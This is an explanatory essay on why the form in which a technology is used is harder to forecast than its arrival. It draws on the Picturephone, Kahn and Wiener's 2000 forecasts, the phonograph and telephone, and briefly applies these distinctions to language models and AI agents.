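# Forecasting the form in which a technology will be used, and what this means for AI

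## The difference between forecasting arrival and forecasting form

Technology forecasting means predicting which inventions will work, when they will work, and how people will use them. A forecaster can get the use badly wrong while getting the other two right, as AT&T did with the Picturephone, a desk telephone with a camera and a small screen. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network at the time, began selling the service to businesses in Pittsburgh in July 1970.

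Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, had devoted a whole issue of its magazine to the Picturephone the year before. In that issue, *The Picture of the Future*, executive vice president Julius Molnar predicted that the Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication before the end of the century, much as the telephone had overtaken letters and telegrams. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, one million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes AT&T's hope that a million sets might make the service "a billion dollar business by 1980".

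Customers paid $150 for installation and then $160 a month for 30 minutes of calls. TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020) puts the monthly charge at about $1,057 in 2020 dollars. Invention & Technology counted 33 Picturephones in Pittsburgh a year after the launch. Chicago, a larger market, peaked at 453 in early 1973. The national figures conflict. Engadget gives about 450 sets in use by 1973, while Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* gives 100 subscribers in that year and nine in 1977. One subscribing company could have several sets, which may explain some of the gap. AT&T gave up national marketing in 1973, after spending about $500 million on development. On any of these counts, it had reached less than half of one percent of its target for 1975.

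Video calls did spread decades later, as a feature of computers, tablets and phones that people had bought for other reasons, and the calls were usually free. Gizmodo observes that the public had expected a single-purpose appliance, like a television or a toaster, and that almost nobody ended up with one.

### The fields of a deployed form

A *capability* is something a technology can do, whether or not anyone sells or uses it. Bell Labs had the capability for video calls by 1956, when it sent recognizable pictures over ordinary telephone wires. *Arrival* is the date at which a capability first works well enough to be used. A reasonable arrival date for the video call is the summer of 1964, when AT&T opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket* (Scientific American, 1964) quotes the company's description of the system as the first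 dialable one "with an acceptable picture". If a usable videophone has to sit on the caller's own desk, the date is 1970. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology among users after its arrival, and for video calls it was negligible for about thirty years.

The *deployed form* of a capability is how people use it in practice. A forecast of form has six fields, and the Picturephone illustrates each one.

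The first difference is in the product. AT&T sold a separate appliance with a black-and-white screen about five inches square, which needed three pairs of wires where a telephone needed one. The product that spread was software on a general-purpose device.

The second field is the user. Irwin Dorros, writing in the same issue as Molnar, expected large corporations with offices in several cities to be the first users and homes to follow gradually. This was the best part of the forecast. Corporations did take up video meetings, and households took up video calls, though on very different equipment from what Dorros described.

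The form of a technology also includes the task people use it for. Bell Labs reported that people new to video calls imagined holding up documents to the camera, while regular users valued seeing the other person's face. The company also expected executives to use the screen to look up data on a distant computer, and Alcoa had built a system for this by 1971. People still use video calls to talk face to face. Looking things up became a huge use of computers, but it has little to do with calling anyone.

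In 1970 the subscribing company paid for the service by the month and by the minute. Today the caller usually pays nothing for the call itself, and the money comes from the sale of devices, internet subscriptions and software licences for employers. In 1970 the telephone company controlled how the product worked and who could use it, and it ran the wires and switches as well as the service. Control has since passed largely to software companies whose programs run over networks that other firms operate.

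The last field is the terms on which people get access. A Picturephone customer accepted an installation fee, a small monthly allowance of calling time and a service that could reach only other Picturephone customers, with long-distance calls promised for later. The usual terms for video calling now are a free account and a program that the other party can install in a minute.

### Why form is harder to forecast than arrival

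Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 0.9 chance of arriving by some date. The forecaster also predicts the user, the payer and the terms, with chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier predictions are right. The chance that the whole forecast is right is the product of the four numbers, 0.135.

P(arrival) × P(user, given arrival) × P(payer, given those) × P(terms, given those) = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.135

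The numbers are invented, but none of them is pessimistic, and the chance that the capability arrives and all three fields are right is still only 0.135, less than one in seven. The chance that the capability arrives but at least one of the three fields is wrong is 0.9 − 0.135 = 0.765, so a forecaster with these beliefs should expect to be right about the technology but wrong about its use about three times in four. If the forecast also filled in the other three fields, each with a 0.7 chance of being right, the chance that the whole forecast is right would fall below 0.05.

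The word "given" matters because the fields depend on one another. An executive does not pay the office telephone bill, so once we know the user is an executive, we can be nearly certain who pays. If that knowledge raises the third number from 0.5 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.135 to 0.243. A forecaster who understands how one field constrains the next can avoid much of the drop in probability that comes from multiplying.

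A forecaster can also make a prediction more likely to come true by making it less specific. "People will see each other while they talk at a distance" was a safe prediction in 1969, and it came true. But it would have done little to help an investor choose between a network of special wires and a cheap camera for computers.

Forecasts of arrival and of form also differ in the evidence available beforehand. Engineers can test in a laboratory whether a picture will cross a telephone line, but only customers can show whether people will pay for it and keep using it after the first month. AT&T did run trials. In 1969 it placed 41 sets in the offices of Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer, and Bell Labs called the users' acceptance "enthusiastic". Molnar drew on the experience of staff at Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters, who were not typical customers. On the same page as his prediction,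 he conceded "how difficult it is to predict the way people will respond". A. Michael Noll, an engineer who later did market research at AT&T, thought the problem was more basic. In remarks reproduced in NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, he argued that once top management has committed to a product, the company's market researchers will report only the good news.

### Errors of form and other errors

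A forecast can fail in several ways that look alike from a distance, and the remedy differs for each.

Getting the date wrong is an error about arrival. AT&T made no significant error of this kind with the Picturephone. In 1969 it scheduled commercial service for the middle of 1970, and the service opened on July 1. Its one miss, small by the standards of technology forecasting, was that it had planned New York as a second launch city but had to drop it because of problems with the network there.

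A forecaster makes an error of rate by predicting the right product and the right users but the wrong speed of adoption. AT&T at first thought its failure was of this kind. According to Invention & Technology, the company conceded that "general residential use" would probably have to wait until the 1990s. This changed the date in its forecast but not the appliance, the subscription or the telephone company's role.

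If a forecast makes an error of form, waiting will not help, because people will adopt something else. One way to tell this from an error of rate is to see what happens when the same form returns at a lower price. AT&T brought back the video telephone in 1992 as the Videophone 2500, which cost $1,500, showed color, and ran over a single ordinary telephone line, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500*. It failed, as the Picturephone had, and so did a wireless version in 2000. This is fairly good evidence against the view that the Picturephone was merely too early. But the test was imperfect, because the 1992 picture was small and ran at ten frames a second at most, and a buyer still needed friends who had bought the same machine.

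Experts at the time disagreed about what the video telephone's failure meant. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll concluded that it had little to do with technology or cost. He argued that seeing the other person added little to a telephone call and made it worse for some users. Part of his evidence was an informal poll of lecture audiences. Some people raised their hands when he asked whether they would like to see the person at the other end, but almost no one did when he asked whether they wanted to be seen. In *Prospects for video telephony* (1995), Kraut and Fish replied that Noll overstated the case. They pointed to field trials with sustained use and expected routine social calls to become the main use at home.

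Kraut and Fish came closer to what happened. Noll's central observation may still be sound. If a picture adds only a little to a call, few people will pay $160 a month or $1,500 for it, but a great many will use it when it is free and they already have a camera in their hand. On that reading, price and convenience matter more than Noll allowed, which fits Gizmodo's remark in 2013 that most people kept video calls for special occasions. It also explains why the skeptics were wrong. Invention & Technology called the Picturephone the technology of the future that "always will be", and judged that face-to-face calling had only a modest market. AT&T had assumed that a working video phone would sell. When it didn't, critics concluded that video calling itself had little future.

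An error about social effects is separate from an error about arrival or form. Molnar expected fewer trips for shopping and business, less need for dense cities, and perhaps an end to the growth of traffic jams. These effects would not necessarily follow even if video calls spread in exactly the form AT&T planned. People who save one journey may make another, and Molnar thought the device would probably strengthen the urge to travel.

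Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, argued that forecasters should try to predict such effects. He did so in the essay "Future? Tense!", which *Stories (by date)*, the index of Fantasy & Science Fiction, lists in the June 1965 issue. In it, he imagines the stories that writers of 1880 might have told about the automobile. In one, the car is described as if it were a horse, with foam on its air intake. Another, "Crunch!", follows a man who spends a whole day looking for somewhere to park. Asimov concludes, as quoted in the forum discussion *Asimov on science fiction*, that "the important prediction is not the automobile, but the parking problem". He had made a similar point in a 1953 essay, cited in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (O'Toole, 2025), where he wrote that the car is easy to predict from 1880 but the traffic problem is "very hard".

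The same passage pairs radio with the soap opera, which is a deployed form of radio, with a maker, an audience and a sponsor. The parking problem, by contrast, is an effect of a particular form of the automobile, in which millions of people own a car, drive it to work and leave it parked all day. If the same engines had gone mainly into buses and taxis, cities would have had far less of a parking problem. To foresee the problem in 1880, someone would first have had to predict who would own cars and what they would use them for.

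### The same terms applied to AI

In AI, too, one capability can reach people in several forms. A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce computer code. An *API*, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its output, usually for a fee that depends on the amount of text. A *chatbot* is a product for conversing with the model by typing or speaking. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

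A forecaster who said in 2015 that computers would write fluent prose within ten years would have been right about arrival. The forecast would have left open whether the revenue would come from software firms paying for an API, employers licensing an agent, or advertisers funding a free chatbot. Each source of revenue gives the supplier a reason to build something different.

Once a capability has arrived, four processes largely determine the form in which it is used. Suppliers and users search for uses, and often settle on one that the inventors did not have in mind. Suppliers need revenue, so they drop the products that nobody will pay for and reshape the others to suit whoever does pay. When advertisers pay, suppliers compete for people's time and alter the product to take up more of it, as broadcasters did with radio. Finally, users have to fit the technology into the work they already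 do, and they adopt it first where the changes required are small compared with the gain.

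## How accurate past forecasts were on arrival and on use

AT&T had a working video telephone ready on schedule but misjudged most of what people would do with it. Writers on technology often present this as the normal pattern. Odlyzko wrote in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* (2010) that "in many, even most, cases" people use a technology quite differently from how its inventors had in mind. The historian Jill Lepore drew a similar conclusion from a set of 1968 forecasts about the world of 2018. According to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), she found that inventors had since produced most of the expected machines, but that most of those machines had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". One of the 1968 forecasters, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly predicted that networks would carry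 pictures, text and commands to distant computers almost as widely as they carried voices, but said he could not guess what this would do to the world.

If the pattern is normal, most predicted technologies should have arrived at about the predicted time, and most of those that arrived should have found uses that the forecasters did not expect. Odlyzko gave no figures for either, and Lepore's conclusion is one historian's reading of one collection. A few researchers have counted, but they have learned much more about arrival than about use, partly because forecasters have seldom treated use as part of their job. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, features and performance of a device or process, and how fast it will spread, but not who will use it or who will pay for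 it.

### How often the predicted technology arrived

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true, even counting those still in progress, and even though the latest had had 36 years to work out. Predictions that things would stay as they were did no better or worse than predictions of change.

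In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reassessed the list after the century ended. Eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry independently rated each item on a five-point scale. They gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good prediction that had come true, a 3 to an innovation that might still happen, a 4 to a wrong prediction, and a 5 if they could not see what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright averaged the ratings and counted an item as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The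 Year 2000"*.

The cutoff was so strict that an item failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. With that 3, the item could pass only if at least one of the other judges found the prediction remarkable and gave it a 1. Some items that nearly every judge thought had come true may therefore have counted as misses, so 45% could be a little too low.

It is still far below what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but decided against it because the same book lists 25 innovations they thought less likely, at even odds "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 1/6 and 5/6. If every item on the main list was likelier than anything on the shorter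 one, each had a chance above 5/6, and Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true.

It is harder to say whether 45% was a poor result for the time. Muehlhauser points out that there is no 1967 poll of experts on the same 100 items, so we cannot tell which ones an informed person would have found obvious. Experts can do worse than a very simple method. Mack's *Is specific technological progress predictable?* describes a Harvard professor in the 1970s who beat the weather bureau by always forecasting that tomorrow would be like today.

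Accuracy also differed greatly between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, and about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct. No other group did better than about 50%. The other groups included defense, aerospace, materials, health and lifestyle, according to the Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967 and continued to do so. Falling costs let more people experiment with the technology, and their work kept the trend going.

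Such a trend can help a forecaster make accurate predictions many years ahead. In 1975 the computer designer Gordon Bell predicted that one type of computer system would cost $8,000 in 1997 and that a small single-user machine, such as an electronic organizer, would cost $100. Bell and Gray (1997) report in *Revolution Yet to Happen* that both predictions came true. Bell did not foresee that mass production would push prices down further or that manufacturers would sell 100 million personal computers a year.

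Extending a trend works much less well when the trend is weak or imaginary. The software engineer Dan Luu scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Only three had made enough clear predictions whose dates had passed, and their accuracy ranged from 3% to 10%. One was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected accelerating growth in nearly every field. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, it was then rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

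The claim that predicted technologies usually arrive is false in general, but it is nearly true for computing and communications, where forecasters had a real trend to follow.

### How loose wording hides errors of form

Some of the best-rated forecasts in Albright's study hardly mentioned form. One of the top four was "inexpensive high-capacity, worldwide, regional, and local (home and business) communication". It would have come true if AT&T had rented a Picturephone to every household, if people had paid by the page to read a central library, or if advertisers had paid for everything. Another of the top four, "pervasive business use of computers", identifies the user but leaves open whether a company would share one large machine or put a small one on every desk.

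A specific forecast can still do well. "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers", which describes a product and an audience, was also in the top four and was among the items on which the judges agreed most. They agreed least on vague phrases such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Vague wording leaves each judge to decide what the forecast was. It also does badly by the National Research Council's standard, which is mainly whether a forecast leads to better decisions.

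One of the four worst-rated forecasts was wrong about how a technology would be used. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power. The explosives had existed since 1945, so nothing fundamental had to be invented, but almost nobody ended up using them for these purposes. Two of the other three forecasts were about human hibernation, and they failed because nobody learned how to do it. Albright's scoring doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

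A forecast's score depends as much on the wording of the scoring rule as on the wording of the forecast. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, in a 2007 assessment, judged about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* to be at least partly right. This does not mean that Wells forecast nearly twice as well as Kahn and Wiener, because Crabtree's standard would presumably give credit to a forecast that got the machine right but the user wrong.

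If forecasters are equally likely to get a technology's form right in every field, errors of form make up a larger share of failed forecasts in fields where arrival is easier to predict, such as computing. Suppose that whenever a technology arrives, the forecaster has a 0.3 chance (an invented number) of having described its form correctly. In computing, if we take the chance of arrival to be Albright's 80%, the technology fails to arrive in 20% of cases and arrives in a different form in another 56%, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Errors of form then make up 56 of every 76 failures, or almost three quarters. In a field where the chance of arrival is 0.4, the technology fails to arrive in 60% of cases and arrives in a different form in 28%, so errors of form make up less than a third of the failures. The same pattern would hold for any other fixed chance of getting the form right, though the 80%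 probably overstates how predictable computing was, because some of its items were so loosely worded.

Wise made the comparison more directly, within one body of forecasts, and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This supports Lepore's impression, and nobody had picked the sample to make that point. But people can get an effect wrong while picturing the form correctly. Odlyzko gives the example of the railroad, which both its supporters and its opponents expected to put an end to the horse. They knew what a railroad was and what it would carry, but they overlooked the trip to the station, which needed horses. As railroads brought more traffic, the number of horses grew, and in Britain it did not peak until 1905. Some of the errors Wise counted must have been of this kind, so his result is good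 evidence that consequences are hard to forecast but only indirect evidence about how well people forecast form.

### Forecasts that described the use in advance

Forecasters have sometimes predicted the form in which a technology would be used very well. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote to the organizers of a new telephone company about how it should develop. He described wires running from houses, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them, and compared this to the supply of gas and water. SPARK Museum's *A Nation United by Telephone* dates the prediction to 1879 and describes it as a telephone in every American home and business. Bell got three fields of the deployed form right, namely the product, the users and the controlling company. His comparison with gas and water also suggested how the company would get paid, since households already paid utilities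 for a connection to a shared network.

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied forecasts about the telephone from 1876 to the Second World War and asked which had been good and why. One failed prediction he studied, that the telephone would defeat crime, came from journalists and reformers, not from the people developing the telephone system or experts in law enforcement. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) later built on Pool's work.

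This suggests that knowing the business helps, which is hard to reconcile with Wise's results. He found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Luu agrees with Pool, having found that the better forecasters knew their subjects in depth, but concedes having picked the good forecasters from memory after everyone on the independent list had done badly. Wise's finding rests on a broader sample. Technical expertise may also be the wrong thing to measure, since knowing how a telephone works is different from knowing what a subscriber would pay for.

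Bell also had the advantage of writing to people who could build what he described. Mack notes that a prediction can fulfil itself by persuading others to act on it. She also reports Herb Brody's warning that people who hope to profit from a technology often make the most misleading predictions about it. Both remarks apply to telephone companies. AT&T's Picturephone failed even though the company had far more money and control in 1970 than Bell's correspondents had in 1878.

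AT&T tried again in 1993 with television advertisements. Each asked whether viewers had ever done some unfamiliar thing with technology, then promised "you will, and the company that will bring it to you: AT&T" (Android Authority, 2018). A retrospective by the public broadcaster KQED found that almost every promise had come true, though "not exactly in the way AT&T predicted". The people in the advertisements bought concert tickets from a cash machine, made video calls from a pay phone and sent a fax from the beach. People now use one phone to buy tickets, make video calls and send messages from the beach. AT&T was right about the tasks and the users but put them on the machines of 1993. Science-fiction writers did the same thing. Evans (2017), in *Asking the wrong questions*, recalls stories in which passengers of interstellar liners stand in line to buy paper tickets.

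AT&T was also wrong about who would supply the technologies. Gizmodo's *AT&T Predicts Future Technologies in 1993, Doesn’t Deliver Them* repeats a reader's remark that nearly all the predictions came true, but "none of them came from AT&T". That is an overstatement if carrying the traffic counts as supplying the service, and KQED says only that other companies brought many of the technologies to market. An AT&T-sponsored article in Wired (2018) says that the advertisements drew on work already under way at Bell Labs. If so, AT&T knew a good deal about what would be possible, but that knowledge was little help in predicting who would sell it.

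The timing of the advertisements is almost impossible to fault, because "you will" has no date. *With Innovation, You Will* counts 14 technologies in them and dates the arrival of the last one to 32 years after the advertisements, in 2025. By its assessment, electronic medical records have fallen furthest short of what AT&T showed.

Jeff Johnson, who had nothing to sell, forecast the internet's business model more accurately. In the mid-1990s Johnson, who chaired Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, worried that large companies would take over the internet and use it to push advertising and online shopping, which KQED describes as his worst case. He correctly identified who would control much of the internet, who would pay for it and what they would want in return.

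Vannevar Bush, an engineer at MIT, foresaw a technology's use but not the machine, the opposite of AT&T's mistake. In 1945 he described a library in which readers could follow links from one document to another, much as people now do on the web. Bell and Gray call the account prophetic but say that Bush based it on the wrong technology. Cases like his are exceptions to any general claim that the use is harder to forecast.

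*The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by the business scholar Clayton Christensen, offers a reason why even short-range forecasts of use can fail. Christensen studied disk drives because their makers replaced products quickly, which let him observe many attempts to sell a new one. He argued that companies can plan sales of a better drive to their existing customers, whose needs they know, but cannot analyze a market that does not exist yet. On this view, use is hard to forecast because the future buyers are unknown, and an engineer's long experience with the product does not change that.

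### Surprising stories and generous judges

Most of these examples are famous because they are surprising. People rarely tell stories about inventions that were used as expected, such as an improved water pump that farmers bought to pump water. This is the main weakness of arguments from well-known cases, including the economist Nathan Rosenberg's examples of inventors who missed the main use of their own inventions. A commenter in the forum discussion *Futurism's Track Record* warns that choosing past predictions unsystematically will favor people who were right or "spectacularly wrong".

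Selective retelling can make unexpected outcomes seem much more common than they are. Suppose 100 technologies arrived, 30 of them in an unexpected form, and writers retell half of those 30 stories but only one in twenty of the other 70. Readers will then come across 15 surprising cases and three or four ordinary ones, and will conclude that technologies take an unexpected form about 80% of the time, rather than 30%.

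Brody's 1991 list of popular predictions, which Mack reproduces, is less open to this objection because it dates from before the outcomes. The list has five items: pocket telephones, hypermedia (linked text, sound and pictures), virtual reality, "intelligent" highways and computers based on neural networks. Pocket telephones and hypermedia came into use more or less as described, although calls are now a small part of what people do with their phones. Virtual reality remains a niche product. Engineers put most of the intelligence into cars rather than roads, and neural networks spread mainly as software on general-purpose chips rather than as a new type of computer. So about two of the five clearly changed form. The sample is tiny, but the result is much less dramatic than the famous stories.

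Hindsight also affects the people who judge forecasts. Kurzweil's admirers credited him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu went through the list behind that claim and arrived at 7%. With a gap that large, the score depends on the judge as well as the forecaster. People who know the outcome can also read it into words that meant something else. Luu's example is Buckminster Fuller, the designer known for the geodesic dome, whom some people credit with predicting Bitcoin. Fuller actually predicted a system of accounts in which wealth was a form of energy and could only increase.

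Judges may also unintentionally hold forecasts of form to a stricter standard than forecasts of arrival. A vague forecast of a capability comes true if anything of the kind appears, while a detailed forecast of a product nearly always gets something wrong, and a critic who looks for an unexpected feature will find one. Some of the apparent gap between forecasting arrival and forecasting use comes from this difference. To measure the gap fairly, a researcher would take a set of forecasts chosen before anyone knew the results, score whether each capability arrived, and, for those that did, score whether the forecast was right about the user, the task, the payer and the supplier. Dated scenarios about AI make some of this possible. Wise's comparison of technical changes with their effects comes close to such a test. It supports the view that consequences are harder to foresee, but not the stronger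 claim that most technologies end up with a use nobody expected.

Even a forecaster with perfect judgment would often be surprised. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls Pool's example of an analyst who faces three possible outcomes with chances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The analyst should name the third as the most likely but expect to be wrong, because the other two have a combined chance of 0.6. Likewise, if a new technology could take three forms with those chances, the best forecast of its form would be wrong six times in ten.

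## How uses are found after a technology arrives

Few analysts know the chance of each possible outcome, as the one in Pool's example does. Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a paper for a 1996 conference, that the people who first worked with the laser or the computer didn't know the chances and often could not have listed the outcomes. Rosenberg thought "ignorance" a better word for this than "uncertainty".

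### Why early uses are hard to see

Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on the laser, recalled that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent the laser because "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications". In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. In 1988 the first fiber-optic one, which used laser light, could carry 40,000, and those of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

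One of the reasons Rosenberg gives for mistakes like this is that new technologies arrive in a crude state. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw only a small market for computers, and Rosenberg thinks he may have been about right for machines of that kind. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences dismissed the gas turbine for aircraft because it believed the engine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

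Even once the laser worked well, it was hard to tell what it would be used for. A better lamp can be used wherever the old lamps were, but the laser did not replace anything, so eye surgeons, textile makers and printer companies each had to find their own use for it. Doctors have also found new uses for existing drugs. They first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than 20 conditions, including some unrelated to the heart.

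A use may also depend on a complementary technology that is still undeveloped. Optical fiber existed in the early 1960s but was too primitive to carry telephone calls, and even in 1981 a book on the telecommunications industry that Rosenberg considered excellent did not discuss it. To see what the laser was worth to Bell, the patent lawyers would have had to foresee usable fiber and think of combining it with the laser. Their answer was correct for the network they had, but it was a poor reason to refuse to apply for a patent. An application costs almost nothing compared with a telephone network, and a company that cannot tell what an invention is for has good reason to secure the rights to it at that price.

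People also tend to picture a new technology as an accessory to the system it will later replace. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railroads as feeders for canals, for use where the terrain was too difficult to dig. Inventors can also make a technology's wider uses harder to foresee by working on narrow tasks. British engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded it as a pump. The largest uses may turn up in an industry the inventor knows nothing about. Aircraft makers, for example, use computers to design wings, and airlines use them to sell seats and, with data from weather satellites, to choose routes that save fuel.

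The remaining difficulties are economic. Concorde flew very well but cost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars. The Walkman combined existing batteries, magnetic tape and earphones. It succeeded because Akio Morita of Sony saw that people would want music while they walked. A technology can also lose a real use to a competitor. Fiber-optic cables damaged the prospects of communication satellites in the 1980s. Between 1850 and 1880, when steamships were already in service, shipbuilders improved sailing ships so much that they needed only a third of the crew.

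Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who replied to Rosenberg at the conference, added that people who expect to lose from an invention often resist it. He also noted that 70 percent of the new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year. Shopkeepers know well how people use everyday goods such as soup and soap, so new technology cannot be the only reason that suppliers guess wrong. Rosenberg called his evidence anecdotal and deliberately chose inventions that became important, so his examples show how people overlook uses but cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

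### How suppliers and users search

Suppliers usually begin by guessing how a new product will be used, based on an older one. Users then try the new product for other things, and suppliers notice, sometimes very slowly, which uses people will pay for.

In *The Phonograph and Its Future* (1878), Thomas Edison wrote that the phonograph's "main utility" would be letter-writing and other dictation, and that he was designing the machine accordingly. A businessman would speak a letter onto a sheet of foil, mail the foil and no longer need a clerk. Edison also listed books for the blind, spelling lessons, talking dolls, clocks that announced lunch, recordings of dying relatives' last words and permanent records of telephone calls. He expected people to use the phonograph a good deal for music. In his main example, a friend sings into the machine on a morning visit and the recording entertains guests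 that evening. He also hoped to reproduce the voice of the soprano Adelina Patti.

According to Historical Voices' *Introduction to Early Voices*, Edison and his competitors first tried to sell phonographs to businesses for dictation, and local sales companies discovered their use for public entertainment. In 1892 *The Phonogram*, the official journal of the American phonograph companies, advertised records of bands, orchestras, banjos and singers, but its October issue still had an article called "Dictators and Dictation".

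Historical Voices adds that the major manufacturers did not anticipate entertainment, which is a little unfair to Edison, who had music on his list 14 years before the advertisement. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) repeats a story that he thought the phonograph had no commercial value, which is even harder to reconcile with the many products he proposed in his article. Edison ranked the uses wrongly, and this mattered because the ranking determined the design. Every owner who wants to take dictation needs a machine that records, whereas most people who want music only need one that plays what a few performers have recorded.

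The telephone companies took longer to find the telephone's main use. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) studied American telephone advertising and found that promoters expected people to use the telephone just as they used the telegraph. Early customers included doctors, drugstores, and business owners who wanted their staff to be able to reach them at home. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* reports that some businessmen would not let their wives tie up the line.

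Other people tried using the telephone to broadcast. At the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876, Bell impressed the judges with a recitation from Hamlet, which required no reply. In Budapest, Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in 1893 that offered news, stock prices and parliamentary reports by day and theater and concerts in the evening. According to American Heritage, it eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. The demand was real, but radio later met it better and put an end to telephone broadcasting.

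Early telephone subscribers called one another to chat. In 1909 one telephone manager surveyed the calls and disapprovingly classed 30% of them, averaging 7.5 minutes, as "idle gossip", though this was one of the telephone's most valuable uses. In Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires* (2026), Fischer describes AT&T letters from the 1890s and 1900s in which a few executives argued for selling the telephone to farmers, working-class households and women who wanted to talk with friends. Colleagues called them "ridiculous dreamers". The company changed course only after its ownership changed around 1907 and managers from sales and public relations replaced those from the telegraph industry. By 1911 a California company was advertising the telephone as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives, and a 1921 Bell advertisement praised the weekly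 family call.

Fischer's 1990 article credits consumers alone with making the telephone sociable. Consumers did find this use, but his later account suggests that competition helped them. AT&T's share of American telephones fell to about half by 1910 as independent companies took customers, which gave it a reason to be less strict about what people used the telephone to talk about. A forecaster in 1900 could have learned a lot from telephone companies' complaints about gossip, because suppliers complain about misuse only when many people are doing it.

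### How one form wins

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) applies a method from the sociology of science to how a technology settles into one form. Sociologists of science had begun to explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way, without assuming that beliefs were accepted because they were true. Likewise, a historian of technology should not assume that a design won because it was the best, since people may have disagreed about what it was supposed to do.

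Pinch and Bijker called this disagreement *interpretive flexibility*, meaning that different groups see different things in the same object. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists these groups as makers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who hated bicycles. An athlete could enjoy the danger that put other riders off. *Closure* happens when the groups stop arguing and one design becomes standard. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes this as the process by which one of many machines became "the bicycle" and people abandoned the rest.

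Closure can come for a reason the inventor did not have in mind. In an example from UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, Dunlop offered the air tire as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. But air tires proved faster, and that won over the racers and other important groups. The notes also describe *rhetorical closure*, in which a supplier simply advertises that a problem has been solved.

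James Utterback and William Abernathy, who studied manufacturing firms in the 1970s, described a similar narrowing within an industry. At first, many firms sell different products and compete by changing them. Eventually one combination of features, the *dominant design*, becomes what buyers expect. Firms then compete mainly on cost and on how they make the product, and many go out of business.

The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996) describes this kind of narrowing in aircraft landing gear. In the early 1930s, some designers put streamlined covers over fixed wheels, while others made the wheels fold away. John Northrop chose covers because they reduced drag almost as much and folding wheels would have interfered with his wing design. Then aircraft got faster, folding mechanisms became more dependable, and in 1940 a rubber ring stopped the leaks in their hydraulics. After about a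 decade, designers agreed that fast aircraft should have folding wheels.

The two theories give a forecaster different things to look for. If interpretive flexibility is high, the outcome depends on which groups have a say and what each of them wants, so a better engineering forecast won't help much. The dominant-design theory predicts that once products start to look alike, there will be fewer firms, lower prices and smaller changes to the product. Neither theory predicts which design will win. Landing gear was easier to forecast than the bicycle because nearly everyone wanted speed and a wind tunnel could measure drag. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a critique of Pinch and Bijker's approach, argues that the approach needs to take more account of organizations and political economy. The history of the telephone supports that criticism, because housewives and AT&T executives both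 had views on what the telephone was for, but only the executives set the company's policy.

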